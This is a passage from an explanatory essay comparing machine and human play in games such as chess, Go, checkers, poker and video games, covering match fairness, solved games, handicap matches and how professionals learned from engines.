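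The men did better against Ace, which won only a third of its matches against Ryuzaki, whose best world ranking was 99th, and half against Igarashi, whose best was 211th. It lost to Ono, who had never ranked above 296th. Hirano guessed that the robot could reach the top ten among women but would be around 50th among men, because men with stronger serves or more power could break through its defence. Ace has not played any of the top men, so its record is weak evidence about the best human performance in the sport.

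Sony AI also notes that all eight players were new to Ace, and that the matches before 25 March had no external umpires. Hirano said that she normally reads an opponent's feelings but could not do this with Ace. She might play better after a month of practice against the robot, but Sony's engineers could also improve it in that time.

### Are the conditions fair?

Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026) reports that the table tennis robot Ace watches the ball through nine cameras around the court. No person can watch from nine places at once. Canaan and colleagues list seven ways in which playing conditions may differ between a machine and a person.

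| What may differ | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | OpenAI Five received the health of every visible unit as data. A person has to click on each unit to see it. |
| Output | A program can give an order directly. A person has to move a mouse and press keys. |
| Experience | A program may have played far more games than its opponent, or none against people. |
| Knowledge | Deep Blue used stored tables of openings and endgames, which a tournament player may not consult. |
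| Computing power | A program tries out moves in memory. A person may not bring a spare board to do the same. |
| Psychology | Kasparov spoke of fear and the need for rest, neither of which affected Deep Blue. |
| Common sense | A person who sees a coin, a spider and a fire in a new game can guess what each one does. |

Most differences between human and machine players favour the machine, though common sense usually favours people. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require a machine practically equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. They are probably right, but few of the conclusions people draw from games depend on complete fairness.

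The headroom claim requires only that both sides perform the same task. A chess move that a program finds by searching millions of positions is still a legal move that a person could have played, so it proves that better play exists, however much practice or electricity the program used. Differences in input and output are more serious because they can change the task. If a program sees information that its opponent has to search for, its win may show only that people would also play better with that information.

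The main complaint about the video game matches was the machines' speed. StarCraft professionals make more than 300 actions a minute, according to Scientific American, and critics of AlphaStar's early wins said it controlled many units at once too efficiently. OpenAI gave its Dota program a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, roughly that of a person, but the AI researcher Mike Cook noticed that it still interrupted spells in ways that seemed impossible for people. Equal reaction times do not make the two sides equally fast, because a person also needs time to notice a spell among everything else on the screen and to aim the mouse.

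An experiment by Vinyals and colleagues suggests that AlphaStar did not win just by clicking quickly. In a simplified version of their training, a program with a lower limit on how fast it could act did much worse, but one with a higher limit also did slightly worse, perhaps because it spent its training perfecting the control of individual units and learned fewer strategies. The final AlphaStar's peak action rates were also well below those of its human opponents. Its rank is therefore decent evidence that it made good decisions, although it could still aim more precisely than a person.

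Organisers can also simplify the game itself. OpenAI's early Dota matches gave each player an invulnerable courier to carry items and left out a powerful monster that teams often fight over. OpenAI later dropped most of these changes, but even the match against OG allowed only a limited selection of heroes. OpenAI's win shows that a machine could beat the champions at that smaller game. Players' years of experience with the full game are less useful when most of the heroes are missing.

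The machine's unfair advantages may be the important part for the consequence claim. Canaan and colleagues cite a defence of AlphaStar that a method meant for real problems should make the most of whatever the machine does well. A company that needs thousands of precise actions a minute has no reason to slow its software down to human speed. A result can therefore be good evidence about a job that rewards speed even when it is poor evidence about strategy in StarCraft.

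### Who counts as "human level"?

Writers can disagree about whether a machine is above human level because they compare it with different people. AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of ranked players, yet The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* (2019) judged it not quite good enough for the annual professional world championship. Both can be correct, because in a league of 100,000 players the remaining 0.2% is 200 people, and they would include the professionals who compete for the title.

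The argument about human limits requires comparing machines with the best human players. A percentile is a poor substitute because it gives the share of people a machine outperforms but doesn't measure how much better the remaining few are.

How close the best players come to the limit of human ability depends on how many people have tried the game. Generals.io has an active community of several thousand. Straka and colleagues call their program superhuman because it led the public rankings for ten weeks in a row and beat the two strongest players. The term is reasonable, but those players are the best of a small group, and a stronger one might appear if the game became as popular as chess. Chess has had professionals for generations, so a machine's lead over the chess champion is better evidence of what people can achieve.

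Programs described as "superhuman" also beat people by very different margins. The Generals.io program lost 36% of its games against one of the two strongest human players, and Niemeijer won 15% of the points against Ataraxos. By the rating calculation above, Carlsen could expect to win less than 2% of the points against a top chess engine.

### How long machines took to pass through the human range

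If the gap between a weak player and a champion were tiny compared with the full range of possible skill, machines would cross it almost at once. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected something similar for intelligence in general. He argued that an average person and Einstein have nearly the same brain, while a mouse and a chimpanzee are very far apart, so a machine that reached the average person's level might reach Einstein's soon afterwards.

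*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 Slate Star Codex essay by Scott Alexander, summarises Katja Grace's finding at AI Impacts that machines have usually progressed slowly through the range of human ability. Chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs also improved gradually until AlphaGo made a large jump.

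The dates below give a rough picture for several games. The intervals start from different levels of play, so they can't be used to rank the games by difficulty.

| Game | Earlier result | Later result | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Mac Hack VI beats Hubert Dreyfus, an amateur (1967) | Deep Blue beats the world champion (1997) | 30 years |
| Go | Handtalk beats an 11-year-old who gives it 11 stones (1997) | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol (2016) | 19 years |
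| Stratego | DeepNash ranks third online (2022) | Ataraxos beats Niemeijer (2025) | 3 years |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five beats semi-professionals (2018) | OpenAI Five beats the world champions (2019) | About a year |
| Table tennis | Ace beats elite players but not professionals (April 2025) | Ace beats seven professionals (by April 2026) | 1 year |

Only the chess and Go rows cover most of the human range. The others begin near the top, and in table tennis machines have not reached champion level. The recent intervals are short partly because of these high starting points and partly because large companies put money and computers into the problem. The table therefore does not prove that machines now cross the whole range in a year or two.

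How sudden the progress in Go appears depends on the starting point. Alexander wrote that Go programs went from never beating a professional in a fair game to beating a top champion in six months, but he also noted the twenty years from Handtalk to AlphaGo. Anyone who watched only games against professionals would have seen a sudden leap, with little warning that the best players were about to lose.

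Alexander considers several explanations for why machines crossed the human range slowly. Grace suggests that harmful mutations make people differ widely in ability, just as breaking random parts of a machine makes it worse without making it any easier to improve. Another possibility is that brains evolved for other things and play chess very inefficiently, so small differences in how well people adapt them to the game produce large differences in play. Or machines may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that their average falls in the human range for a while. Alexander finds none of these fully satisfying and wonders whether the human range is just very wide.

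Chess programs took decades to cross the range of human skill, and they kept improving after they passed the champion. The champion's level had no special importance for the methods programmers used. A machine that has stayed at the level of a good amateur for years may still pass the champion later.

### David Levy's bets

In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet AI researchers that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating the program Chess 4.7. The researchers had overestimated how fast they could improve their programs.

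Machines were still far behind in 1985, when Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and beat them all. In 1989 he also beat Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue. Levy predicted before the 1996 match that Kasparov would win all six games, and oliviahelens quotes Levy as saying, "I'd stake my life on it." Kasparov won, but Deep Blue took two of the six points, and it won the rematch a year later.

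Levy picked the right winner both times, but the margin in 1996 was a better guide to later results. The machine took a third of the points from the world champion, so it did not need to improve much to win.

A similar prediction about League of Legends, another team video game, has yet to be tested. In November 2025 Elon Musk challenged the reigning world champions, T1, to play Grok 5, a general-purpose model from his company xAI. Grok would watch the screen through a camera and react and click no faster than a professional. T1's star player, Lee Sang-hyeok, known as Faker, said that his team could win, though he granted that AI may already have beaten humans at chess. International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* reported that the match still had no date as of April 2026.

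## Solved games and handicap games: how far people are from perfect play

A match between a champion and a machine gives only a lower bound on how far people are from perfect play. In a few games, however, researchers have worked out what perfect play achieves, so they can compare people with it directly.

### What solving a game means

Solving a game means working out its result when neither side makes a mistake. In *Checkers is solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) distinguish three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives the result but no way of achieving it. In Hex, for example, the first player can always win, but on large boards nobody knows how. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves the result from the starting position. A strong solution gives the result for every position that can arise.

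An ultra-weak solution doesn't help researchers judge how well people play. A weak solution provides an opponent that never does worse than the game's true result, so people can test themselves against it. With a strong solution, researchers can mark every move in a person's game as right or wrong.

### Checkers

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many to list. Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta began work on it in 1989 and approached it from both ends of the game. Working backwards, they started with one-piece positions, which are trivial wins. They then found the result of every two-piece position by following its moves until they reached a known position or a repetition. They repeated this for positions with up to ten pieces, which gave them a database of 39 trillion positions.

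The forward search started from the opening and followed each line of play until it reached the database. To prove that Black can at least draw, a program needs only one good move for Black in each position, although it must check every reply by White. In the best case, this reduces the number of positions to search to about the square root of the total. The proof, completed in 2007, showed that checkers is a draw, as grandmasters had suspected for decades. According to Kenneth Chang, a checkers hobbyist confirmed major parts of the proof with a different program.

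The best human checkers player was Marion Tinsley, who lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Because the starting position is a draw with perfect play, he must have made at least one mistake in each of those losses. So few losses suggest that he was very close to perfect play, at least in avoiding defeat. But they don't include games he drew from a winning position. His opponents may also have tested him less than they could have. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* reports that they played dull games against him in the hope of a draw.

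In 1992 Tinsley narrowly beat Chinook, the Alberta team's program. He withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness and died eight months later, so nobody found out which of them was better. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any living player. Schaeffer said in Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* that a person could at best draw against the finished program, and only by playing perfectly. The best players rarely lost, but they still had things to learn about the game. The same article describes a position that masters had considered a win for White for 97 years, until Chinook proved them wrong in less than a second.

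Schaeffer and colleagues note that their checkers proof does not necessarily show how to win after an opponent makes a losing mistake. A program that relied only on the proof would never lose, but it might draw with weak players whom Tinsley would have beaten.

### Limit hold'em

Heads-up limit hold'em is a form of poker for two players with fixed bet sizes. Bowling, Burch and colleagues solved it almost exactly with a program called Cepheus (*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, 2017). A strategy's exploitability is the average amount per hand that the best possible opponent could win from it, which is zero for a perfect strategy if the players take turns as dealer.

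Cepheus reduced its exploitability to nearly zero by playing against itself. At each decision, it kept a running total of how much better each alternative would have done, called its regret, and then chose the alternatives with positive regret more often. After 1,579 rounds, which took 68.5 days on 200 computers, its exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because nobody could reliably detect so small a flaw by playing. They imagine someone who plays the best possible counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That is about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, so the average over a lifetime has a standard deviation of

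5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.00064 big blinds.

To be 95% confident of a real advantage, the player would need an average win of about 1.64 times this, or 1.05 thousandths of a big blind, which is more than any opponent can expect to win against Cepheus.

Visitors to the team's website played more than 3.5 million hands against Cepheus. Bowling and colleagues took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands and split each one's hands into two sets, one to rank the players and the other to measure their losses, so that the same lucky streak would not affect both. The weakest fifth lost 225 thousandths of a big blind per hand and the best fifth lost 87. Professionals commonly hope to win about 50 from a weaker opponent, so even the best fifth could improve a lot.

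These visitors were not necessarily experts, and the evidence about professionals is indirect. An earlier program, Polaris, narrowly lost a match to professionals in 2007, and an updated version narrowly won one in 2008. Cepheus later beat the 2008 version by about 22 thousandths per hand. If the professionals were about as good as that version, they would probably have lost to Cepheus at a similar rate, though the two matches were too close to establish this firmly.

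A player who loses slowly to a perfect strategy may still be far from perfect. The table lists Bowling and colleagues' figures for several programs, in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to the best possible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235.3 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37.1 |

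Cepheus plays safely and doesn't try to find an opponent's weaknesses. An opponent that knew each program's weaknesses could have won ten times as much as Cepheus did from Polaris, and over twenty times as much from the 2009 version of Hyperborean. A person's loss to Cepheus is therefore also a lower bound on their distance from perfect play, which may be much greater than 22 or 87 thousandths.

### Othello

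In Othello, also called Reversi, players flip each other's discs. Takizawa (2023) claims in *Othello is Solved* to have weakly solved the game, and concludes that perfect play leads to a draw, as human experts had predicted. He selected 2,587 positions with 50 empty squares that would together prove the draw, then checked them by solving about 1.5 billion later positions with 36 empty squares.

The blog Computational Complexity (2023) pointed out soon afterwards that nobody had independently verified the result. A Japanese article explaining the claim, *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (2024), said it had still not been peer-reviewed or replicated. Takizawa thinks it very unlikely that a computing error would change the result, and he has published his code and data.

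Even if the proof is correct, it is only weak evidence about people. Takizawa did not compare the solution with champions' games, and he does not guarantee that his program will exploit an opponent's blunder. *Semi-Strongly solved* (Takizawa, 2024) proposes a stronger standard, which requires correct play in every position that can arise as long as one side has made no mistakes. Takizawa has met this standard for Othello on a smaller, six-by-six board.

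### Chess endgames

Nobody has solved chess from the starting position, but computers have solved it for positions with few pieces left. As in checkers, they work backwards from the end of the game, and the results go into endgame tables, which give the outcome of each position under perfect play. According to *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018), the tables for up to seven pieces take up about 140 terabytes. They include a position in which one side can force checkmate, but only after 545 moves. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, says that the correct moves in endgames can look artificial and counter-intuitive.

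Endgame tables let researchers count the mistakes of strong players without relying on an engine's evaluation. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, took every position with six or fewer pieces from about a million tournament games by the world's strongest players. They excluded positions that were already lost, which left 880,000 decisions. They did the same for 200 million games between amateurs on an internet server. They counted a move as a blunder only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

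They found that the danger of a position matters a great deal. If β is the share of legal moves that are blunders, a player who moves at random blunders with probability β. Anderson and colleagues modelled real players as c times more likely to choose any given sound move than any given blunder, which makes the probability of a blunder

β / (c(1 − β) + β).

The best-fitting value of c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. The table shows the rates the formula gives, which approximate the true rates.

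| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs (c = 15) | Tournament players (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 38% | 8% |

A tournament player who faces twenty decisions of the middle kind has about an 18% chance of blundering at least once, if the decisions are independent. The two columns differ in thinking time as well as skill, because most of the amateurs had only three minutes for the whole game.

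Anderson and colleagues also found that players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions where 90% of the possible moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were. In a few common positions, stronger amateurs made more mistakes than weaker ones. No single number therefore describes how far a player is from perfect play, because the error rate depends on the positions the player faces.

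The tables show directly that the best chess players could play endgames better. They don't cover openings or middlegames, which have far more pieces and often more ways to go wrong. They also treat all drawing moves as equal, even if one is much harder for the opponent to answer.

### What draws between engines show

Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, so a full solution is a long way off. Until then, estimates of how close engines are to perfect play have to rely on indirect evidence.

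When the strongest chess engines play each other from the normal starting position, most games end in draws, so tournament organisers often use lopsided openings to get more decisive results. Correspondence chess players, who are allowed to consult engines, also draw most of their games. We would expect this if chess is a draw with perfect play and engines rarely make a mistake serious enough to lose.

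But draws also hide differences in skill. Suppose an engine draws 95% of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest. The perfect player scores 0.525 per game, which corresponds to a lead of only 17 rating points. The engine might still make many small errors that worsen its position, but not enough to lose. Two engines can also draw because they misjudge the same positions. Similarly, the best of Bowling and colleagues' poker programs beat one another by tiny margins while differing widely in exploitability.

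Another sign of how close an engine is to perfect play is how much it improves with more time per move. If the first doubling of its time adds 50 rating points and each later doubling adds 80% as much as the one before, all the doublings together can add only 250 points. This pattern would suggest that the engine is approaching a limit, but it may be a limit of the engine's method that a new method could exceed. Rating gains also shrink when almost every game is a draw, even if the engine's moves keep improving. Tests from lopsided openings are more informative because a small error is more likely to change the result.

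These signs make it plausible that top engines would rarely lose from the normal starting position, even to a perfect player. They are much weaker evidence of how many mistakes people make.

### Chess with pieces missing

Handicap games also show how far people are from perfect play. Nobody has solved chess with an extra knight for one side, but a perfect player with that advantage would almost certainly win. A grandmaster who has the extra knight and only draws has therefore almost certainly made at least one serious mistake.

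For years, engines that started without a knight could not reliably beat grandmasters. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the engine Komodo Dragon played three matches against grandmasters with this handicap, winning three games, drawing eight and losing ten. Developers then adapted Leela Chess Zero, an engine based on a neural network, to play with pieces missing. Under the same time limit, it beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match, winning 14 games, drawing two and losing two.

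Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the Leela odds programs, has organised or reported many later contests. His *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* describes three matches Leela played against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players at fast chess. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin won a much slower match (Kaufman, 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*), in which he had an hour for each game and Leela moved almost instantly (Leela Chess Zero, 2025, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*).

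In November 2025, 19 players at a club in Jerusalem played slow games against Leela, which started most of them without one of its rooks. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports these games and some fast games against grandmasters from the world's top 50. In the games for Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela started without its queen and its opponents started without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games.

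| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time per player | Leela's result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses | Marcogio9 |
| Knight | Benjamin | 60 min + 30 s | Lost the match | Kaufman |
| Knight | Nakamura | A few minutes | Won 14–2 | Kaufman |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | Won 9½–4½ | Kaufman |
| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses | Leela Chess Zero |
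| Rook | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | 90 min + 30 s | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s | Lost 14–20 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet, the fastest form | Drew the match | Kaufman |

The grandmasters from the top 50 won only 9 of their 59 games with an extra rook. Chess teachers consider an extra rook enough to win easily, so this is strong evidence that even the best players make serious mistakes when they have only a few minutes.

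Thinking time makes a large difference. Playing without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Leela moved quickly in Jerusalem too, so the difference comes mainly from the people, who made better moves when they had longer to think. Winning was still hard with an hour and a half. None of the Jerusalem players won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by the website Lichess with Stockfish, and some lost with 90 to 92%.

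Results from open challenges need more careful interpretation than match results, because a prize for the first person to get ahead favours people who keep trying. Xiong won the prize only after coming back from a losing record on his first day, and other grandmasters tried and failed. Statistics from casual online games can mislead in the other direction. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that they make Leela look better than it is, and one user played over a thousand of the games.

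### From one pawn to 2.4 pawns

Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that machines led by one pawn when they first overtook people and lead by 2.4 pawns now, but he gave no source for either figure. Kaufman's data can be used to check the 2.4-pawn figure.

Kaufman measures handicaps in pawns, where one pawn is the handicap of removing the pawn in front of the king's bishop. He estimates a missing knight at about 3.0 pawns, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4.0 and a queen at 8.0. He also estimates that in slow games Leela would score 50% against a player rated about 2400 when playing without a rook, and against one rated about 2600 when playing without a knight. One pawn is therefore worth about 200 rating points in this range. Extrapolating at that rate gives the following rough results.

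| Opponent's rating | Handicap for an even match in slow games |
|---|---|
| 2400 | 4.0 pawns |
| 2600 | 3.0 pawns |
| 2720 | 2.4 pawns |
| 2839 (Carlsen, February 2026) | 1.8 pawns |

Alexander's 2.4 pawns thus fits slow games against a typical top-50 grandmaster. It is somewhat high for Carlsen, although the last two rows assume that the straight line continues beyond Kaufman's estimates. Leela also played fast on a home computer, and might overcome a larger handicap with more time.

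A handicap of 2.4 pawns is far too small to make fast games even. Leela scored 75% against top-50 grandmasters while giving them a handicap of about four pawns. Giving a queen for a knight is a handicap of about five pawns by subtraction, though piece values do not add up exactly. Kaufman thinks only unusually strong grandmasters can win with that handicap. The handicap that would make blitz games against top players even is probably between four and five pawns.

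The one-pawn figure for the late 1990s is harder to check. Deep Blue's narrow win in 1997 is consistent with a small lead, but neither side had a handicap in that match. The lead has certainly grown since then, though exactly how much depends on the opponents, the time limit and the program.

Alexander also reports in a footnote that Fable, an AI model, predicts that perfect play would level off three to five pawns above grandmasters, and that no machine could ever win if it started without its queen. Leela has already drawn a bullet match with Nakamura at queen odds. Kaufman says a person needs to be nearly as strong as an international master, one title below grandmaster, to break even at queen odds in blitz. Fable's prediction about queen odds can therefore hold only against strong players with plenty of time.

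### Better moves or better traps

A handicap measures two abilities at once. One is finding moves close to perfect play, and the other is getting people to make mistakes.

Perfect play alone offers little help to a player who starts without a rook. Every move loses against a perfect opponent, so an endgame table that lists only wins, draws and losses would mark every move as a loss. A machine that chose among them at random might lose quickly. To have a chance against a person, it has to choose the moves that people find hardest to answer.

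Marcogio9 explains that Leela's developers improved its network with knight-odds games against an engine that imitated strong human players. Playing without a knight, Komodo Dragon scored 33% against grandmasters, and the adapted Leela scored 83% against Lenderman. If these opponents were similar in strength, the difference is worth about 400 rating points. Much of that gain probably came from learning what mistakes people make, so it doesn't measure how much closer engines had moved to perfect play.

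Leela's style supports this interpretation. It avoids exchanging pieces even when avoiding an exchange makes its position objectively worse, because the opponent's extra piece matters more as the board empties. In the queen-for-knight games, it often steered towards blocked positions where people could not see how to make progress without giving material back. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average, which gave people many chances to make a mistake. Kaufman expects odds programs to keep improving much faster than programs can in standard chess. That would make sense if ordinary engines have little left to gain against one another, while odds programs can still get much better at exploiting people.

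People can make such exploitation harder. The grandmaster David Navara played Leela at knight odds in March 2024, when he ranked 24th in the world at rapid chess (Kaufman, 2024, *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match*). Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster and chess writer, says Navara set himself rules that included keeping his king safe, exchanging queens when possible and aiming for quiet positions. Navara did so well that he shortened the time limit to give Leela a better chance.

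The size of a handicap in pawns therefore depends on how well the machine sets problems for people. If developers trained a program to set better ones, the handicap would grow even if grandmasters played as well as before. Alexander can still call it a lower bound on how much people give away, since a perfect player would not make their mistakes. But it measures what they give away to an opponent that tries hard to make them err, and they might give away much less to one that simply played good moves.

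### Extra stones in Go

In a handicap game of Go, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with two extra stones in each game, which suggests that the top human player needs about that much help. Three games are too few to settle this, because Shin would have had a 50% chance of winning at least two of them if two stones made the sides exactly equal.

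In even games between professionals, White receives about seven points for moving second. If that makes the game fair, moving first instead of second is worth about 14 points, and starting with two stones, without compensation for White, is worth about 21. A perfect player might be able to give Shin more than two stones, but nobody knows how many.

KataGo's result also may not be comparable with Leela's. Leela's developers trained it to recover from a bad start against people, and an engine trained mainly for even games may handle a handicap less well. Go players could find that a program trained for handicap games can give more stones, just as chess players found that such a program can give a knight.

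### How much is a head start worth?

In chess, a large head start does not guarantee victory over a much better player. An extra rook was not enough for most top-50 grandmasters with three minutes on the clock, nor for most of the Jerusalem players with 90 minutes. But Benjamin won with an extra knight when he had an hour, and Xiong beat Leela, even in fast games, when Leela started without its queen and Xiong started without a knight.

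The amount of skill needed to overcome a head start differs from game to game. Noughts and crosses is an extreme case, because no amount of skill can overcome even the smallest head start. Suppose a player may place two marks before the opponent's first move, and puts them in the centre and a corner. The opponent has to block the opposite corner. The player then takes another corner and threatens to complete two lines at once, so even a machine that plays perfectly would lose from the opponent's position.

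In Bowling and colleagues' results for limit hold'em, the dealer's seat is worth about 88.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand under perfect play. The best fifth of visitors lost 87 thousandths per hand to Cepheus when the seat alternated. If they played equally well in both seats, they would have broken even as dealer on every hand. The weakest fifth lost 225 thousandths per hand and would still have lost with that advantage.

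The rules determine how quickly an advantage grows and how many chances the stronger side has to win it back. In chess, the player with more material can exchange pieces until little else remains, but has to avoid serious mistakes for dozens of moves. Poker players start afresh with every hand, so the same small advantage can recur thousands of times. Even within chess, the value of a rook depends on the time control. Alexander's use of pawns to estimate headroom in forecasting therefore needs an argument that forecasting is like chess in these respects, because chess results alone can't show this.

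## Whether people catch up by study or by numbers

People may be able to close a gap with machines by studying what a machine does, or by having many people work on the same problem. Study had not closed the gap in Go by July 2026. Ten years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the top-ranked player still took two extra stones against KataGo. The handicap doesn't measure how much people had improved in those ten years, but the quality of their moves gives some idea.

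### What Go players learned from machines

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They had KataGo choose its own move in each position, then estimate the chance of winning after its move and after the professional's. If the engine's move gave a 55% chance and the professional's gave 52%, the professional's move lost three points and scored 97 out of 100. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from engines.

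The scores hardly changed for 66 years, then rose after 2016 by about 0.6 points per move. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the engine's estimates can be added together, a modern professional would gain about 18 points on an equally talented one from 2015. That would raise the modern player's chance of winning from 50% to 68%.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) looks more closely at when the improvement came, using another engine, Leela Zero, to score 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and early 2020. Play improved very little after March 2016, when people could see AlphaGo's moves but not the reasons for them. It improved markedly after October 2017, when Leela Zero became public and players could see how an engine would answer any move. Professionals who could not use the programs during military service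 did not improve, which is good evidence that engines caused the change.

Memorising the engines' moves probably doesn't explain all of the players' improvement. About 40% of the moves in the longer study matched KataGo's choice, but that figure covers the whole period from 1950, so many of the matches cannot be copies. When Shin and colleagues removed the matching moves, the rest showed a similar rise. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had departed from every earlier game in the database by move 21, so players were almost always facing whole-board positions they could not have memorised from those games. They may still have learned local patterns by heart, since a familiar corner can appear on an otherwise new board.

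New moves also improved relative to other moves. In each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that led to a sequence nobody had played before. Before 2016 these moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, but afterwards the difference was about 0.09. Players also left known sequences earlier. They were probably not just repeating engines' discoveries, because adding 600,000 engine moves to the historical record hardly changed the trend.

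One weakness of these studies is that they use an engine to score players who train with similar engines. A professional who picked up an engine's mistaken move choices would score higher without playing better.

### How much of the gap in Go remains

In the 2020 study, Shin and colleagues found that professionals' moves lowered their chance of winning by an average of 3.49 percentage points each. The median was only 1.68, so a minority of bad moves accounted for much of the loss. At about 108 moves per player, the average adds up to nearly 380 points a game. A player can lose that much and still win only because the opponent also makes many mistakes, which a strong engine would rarely do.

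A gain of 0.6 points on each of the first 30 moves, or 18 in all, is small compared with 380. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different engines, and the 380 figure includes games from both before and after the improvement.

Most of the improvement came where people were already fairly good. The gap narrowed in the first 50 moves but did not visibly change between moves 51 and 140, where it was largest. Shin and colleagues suggest that middlegame positions may be too complex and too different from one another for people to draw general lessons from them.

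Another possibility is that professionals now face harder positions, in which making the same number of mistakes as before would mean they had improved. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, found that since 2016 professionals have left more parts of the board unsettled at once, as engines do.

Cerioli and colleagues also compared 200 games between modern professionals with 200 games from computer tournaments. They counted a move as an error if, by KataGo's estimate, it lost more than three points on the final score. While each side still had at least a 10% chance of winning, people made errors on 4.4% of moves and engines on 2.1%. Over all moves, engines had the higher error rate, 21% against 5% for people, but engines give points away when they are safely ahead and play on in hopeless positions where people resign.

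The professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves. Their error rate rose to between 5% and 10% in the middlegame and approached 15% around move 180, perhaps partly because they were tired or short of time.

The engines' figure of 2.1% is not a good estimate for the best machines. Some of the engines were only as strong as amateurs, which probably raised the figure. But their games became one-sided sooner, so more of the counted moves came from the opening, where people, and perhaps weak engines too, err less often.

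When the longer study ended in 2021, professionals had been using public engines for only about four years. Players who grow up with them may learn more. But Cerioli and colleagues found that style changed fastest between 2016 and 2019 and then levelled off, so players may have absorbed the easiest lessons first.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

An engine can show a chess player the best move, but the player usually has to guess why it is best. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves.

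AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues searched these lists for patterns that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped an earlier version of AlphaZero improve, a test that removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining patterns because these fit human games at least as well as AlphaZero's.

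Four grandmasters each tried puzzles based on three or four of these ideas, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new puzzles on the same ideas. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the results are anonymous.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
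|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The improvement is 22 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 4 to 40 if every puzzle counts as an independent trial. Scores rose on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the same square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later for a bishop and a knight. Without that advance, the sacrifice would lose the game for White. The grandmaster saw the point once AlphaZero's analysis was available, and called the bishop move "clever".

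Another grandmaster did not learn an idea that involved giving up material, and sometimes making the king less safe, to gain space. Schut and colleagues think such ideas are hard to absorb because players learn early to bring the king to safety.

No comparison group took the second test without the lesson. The grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to look for strange moves, although Schut and colleagues think this less likely with such experienced players. Only AlphaZero's own move counted as correct, and the grandmasters often mentioned that move in their notes but then chose another.

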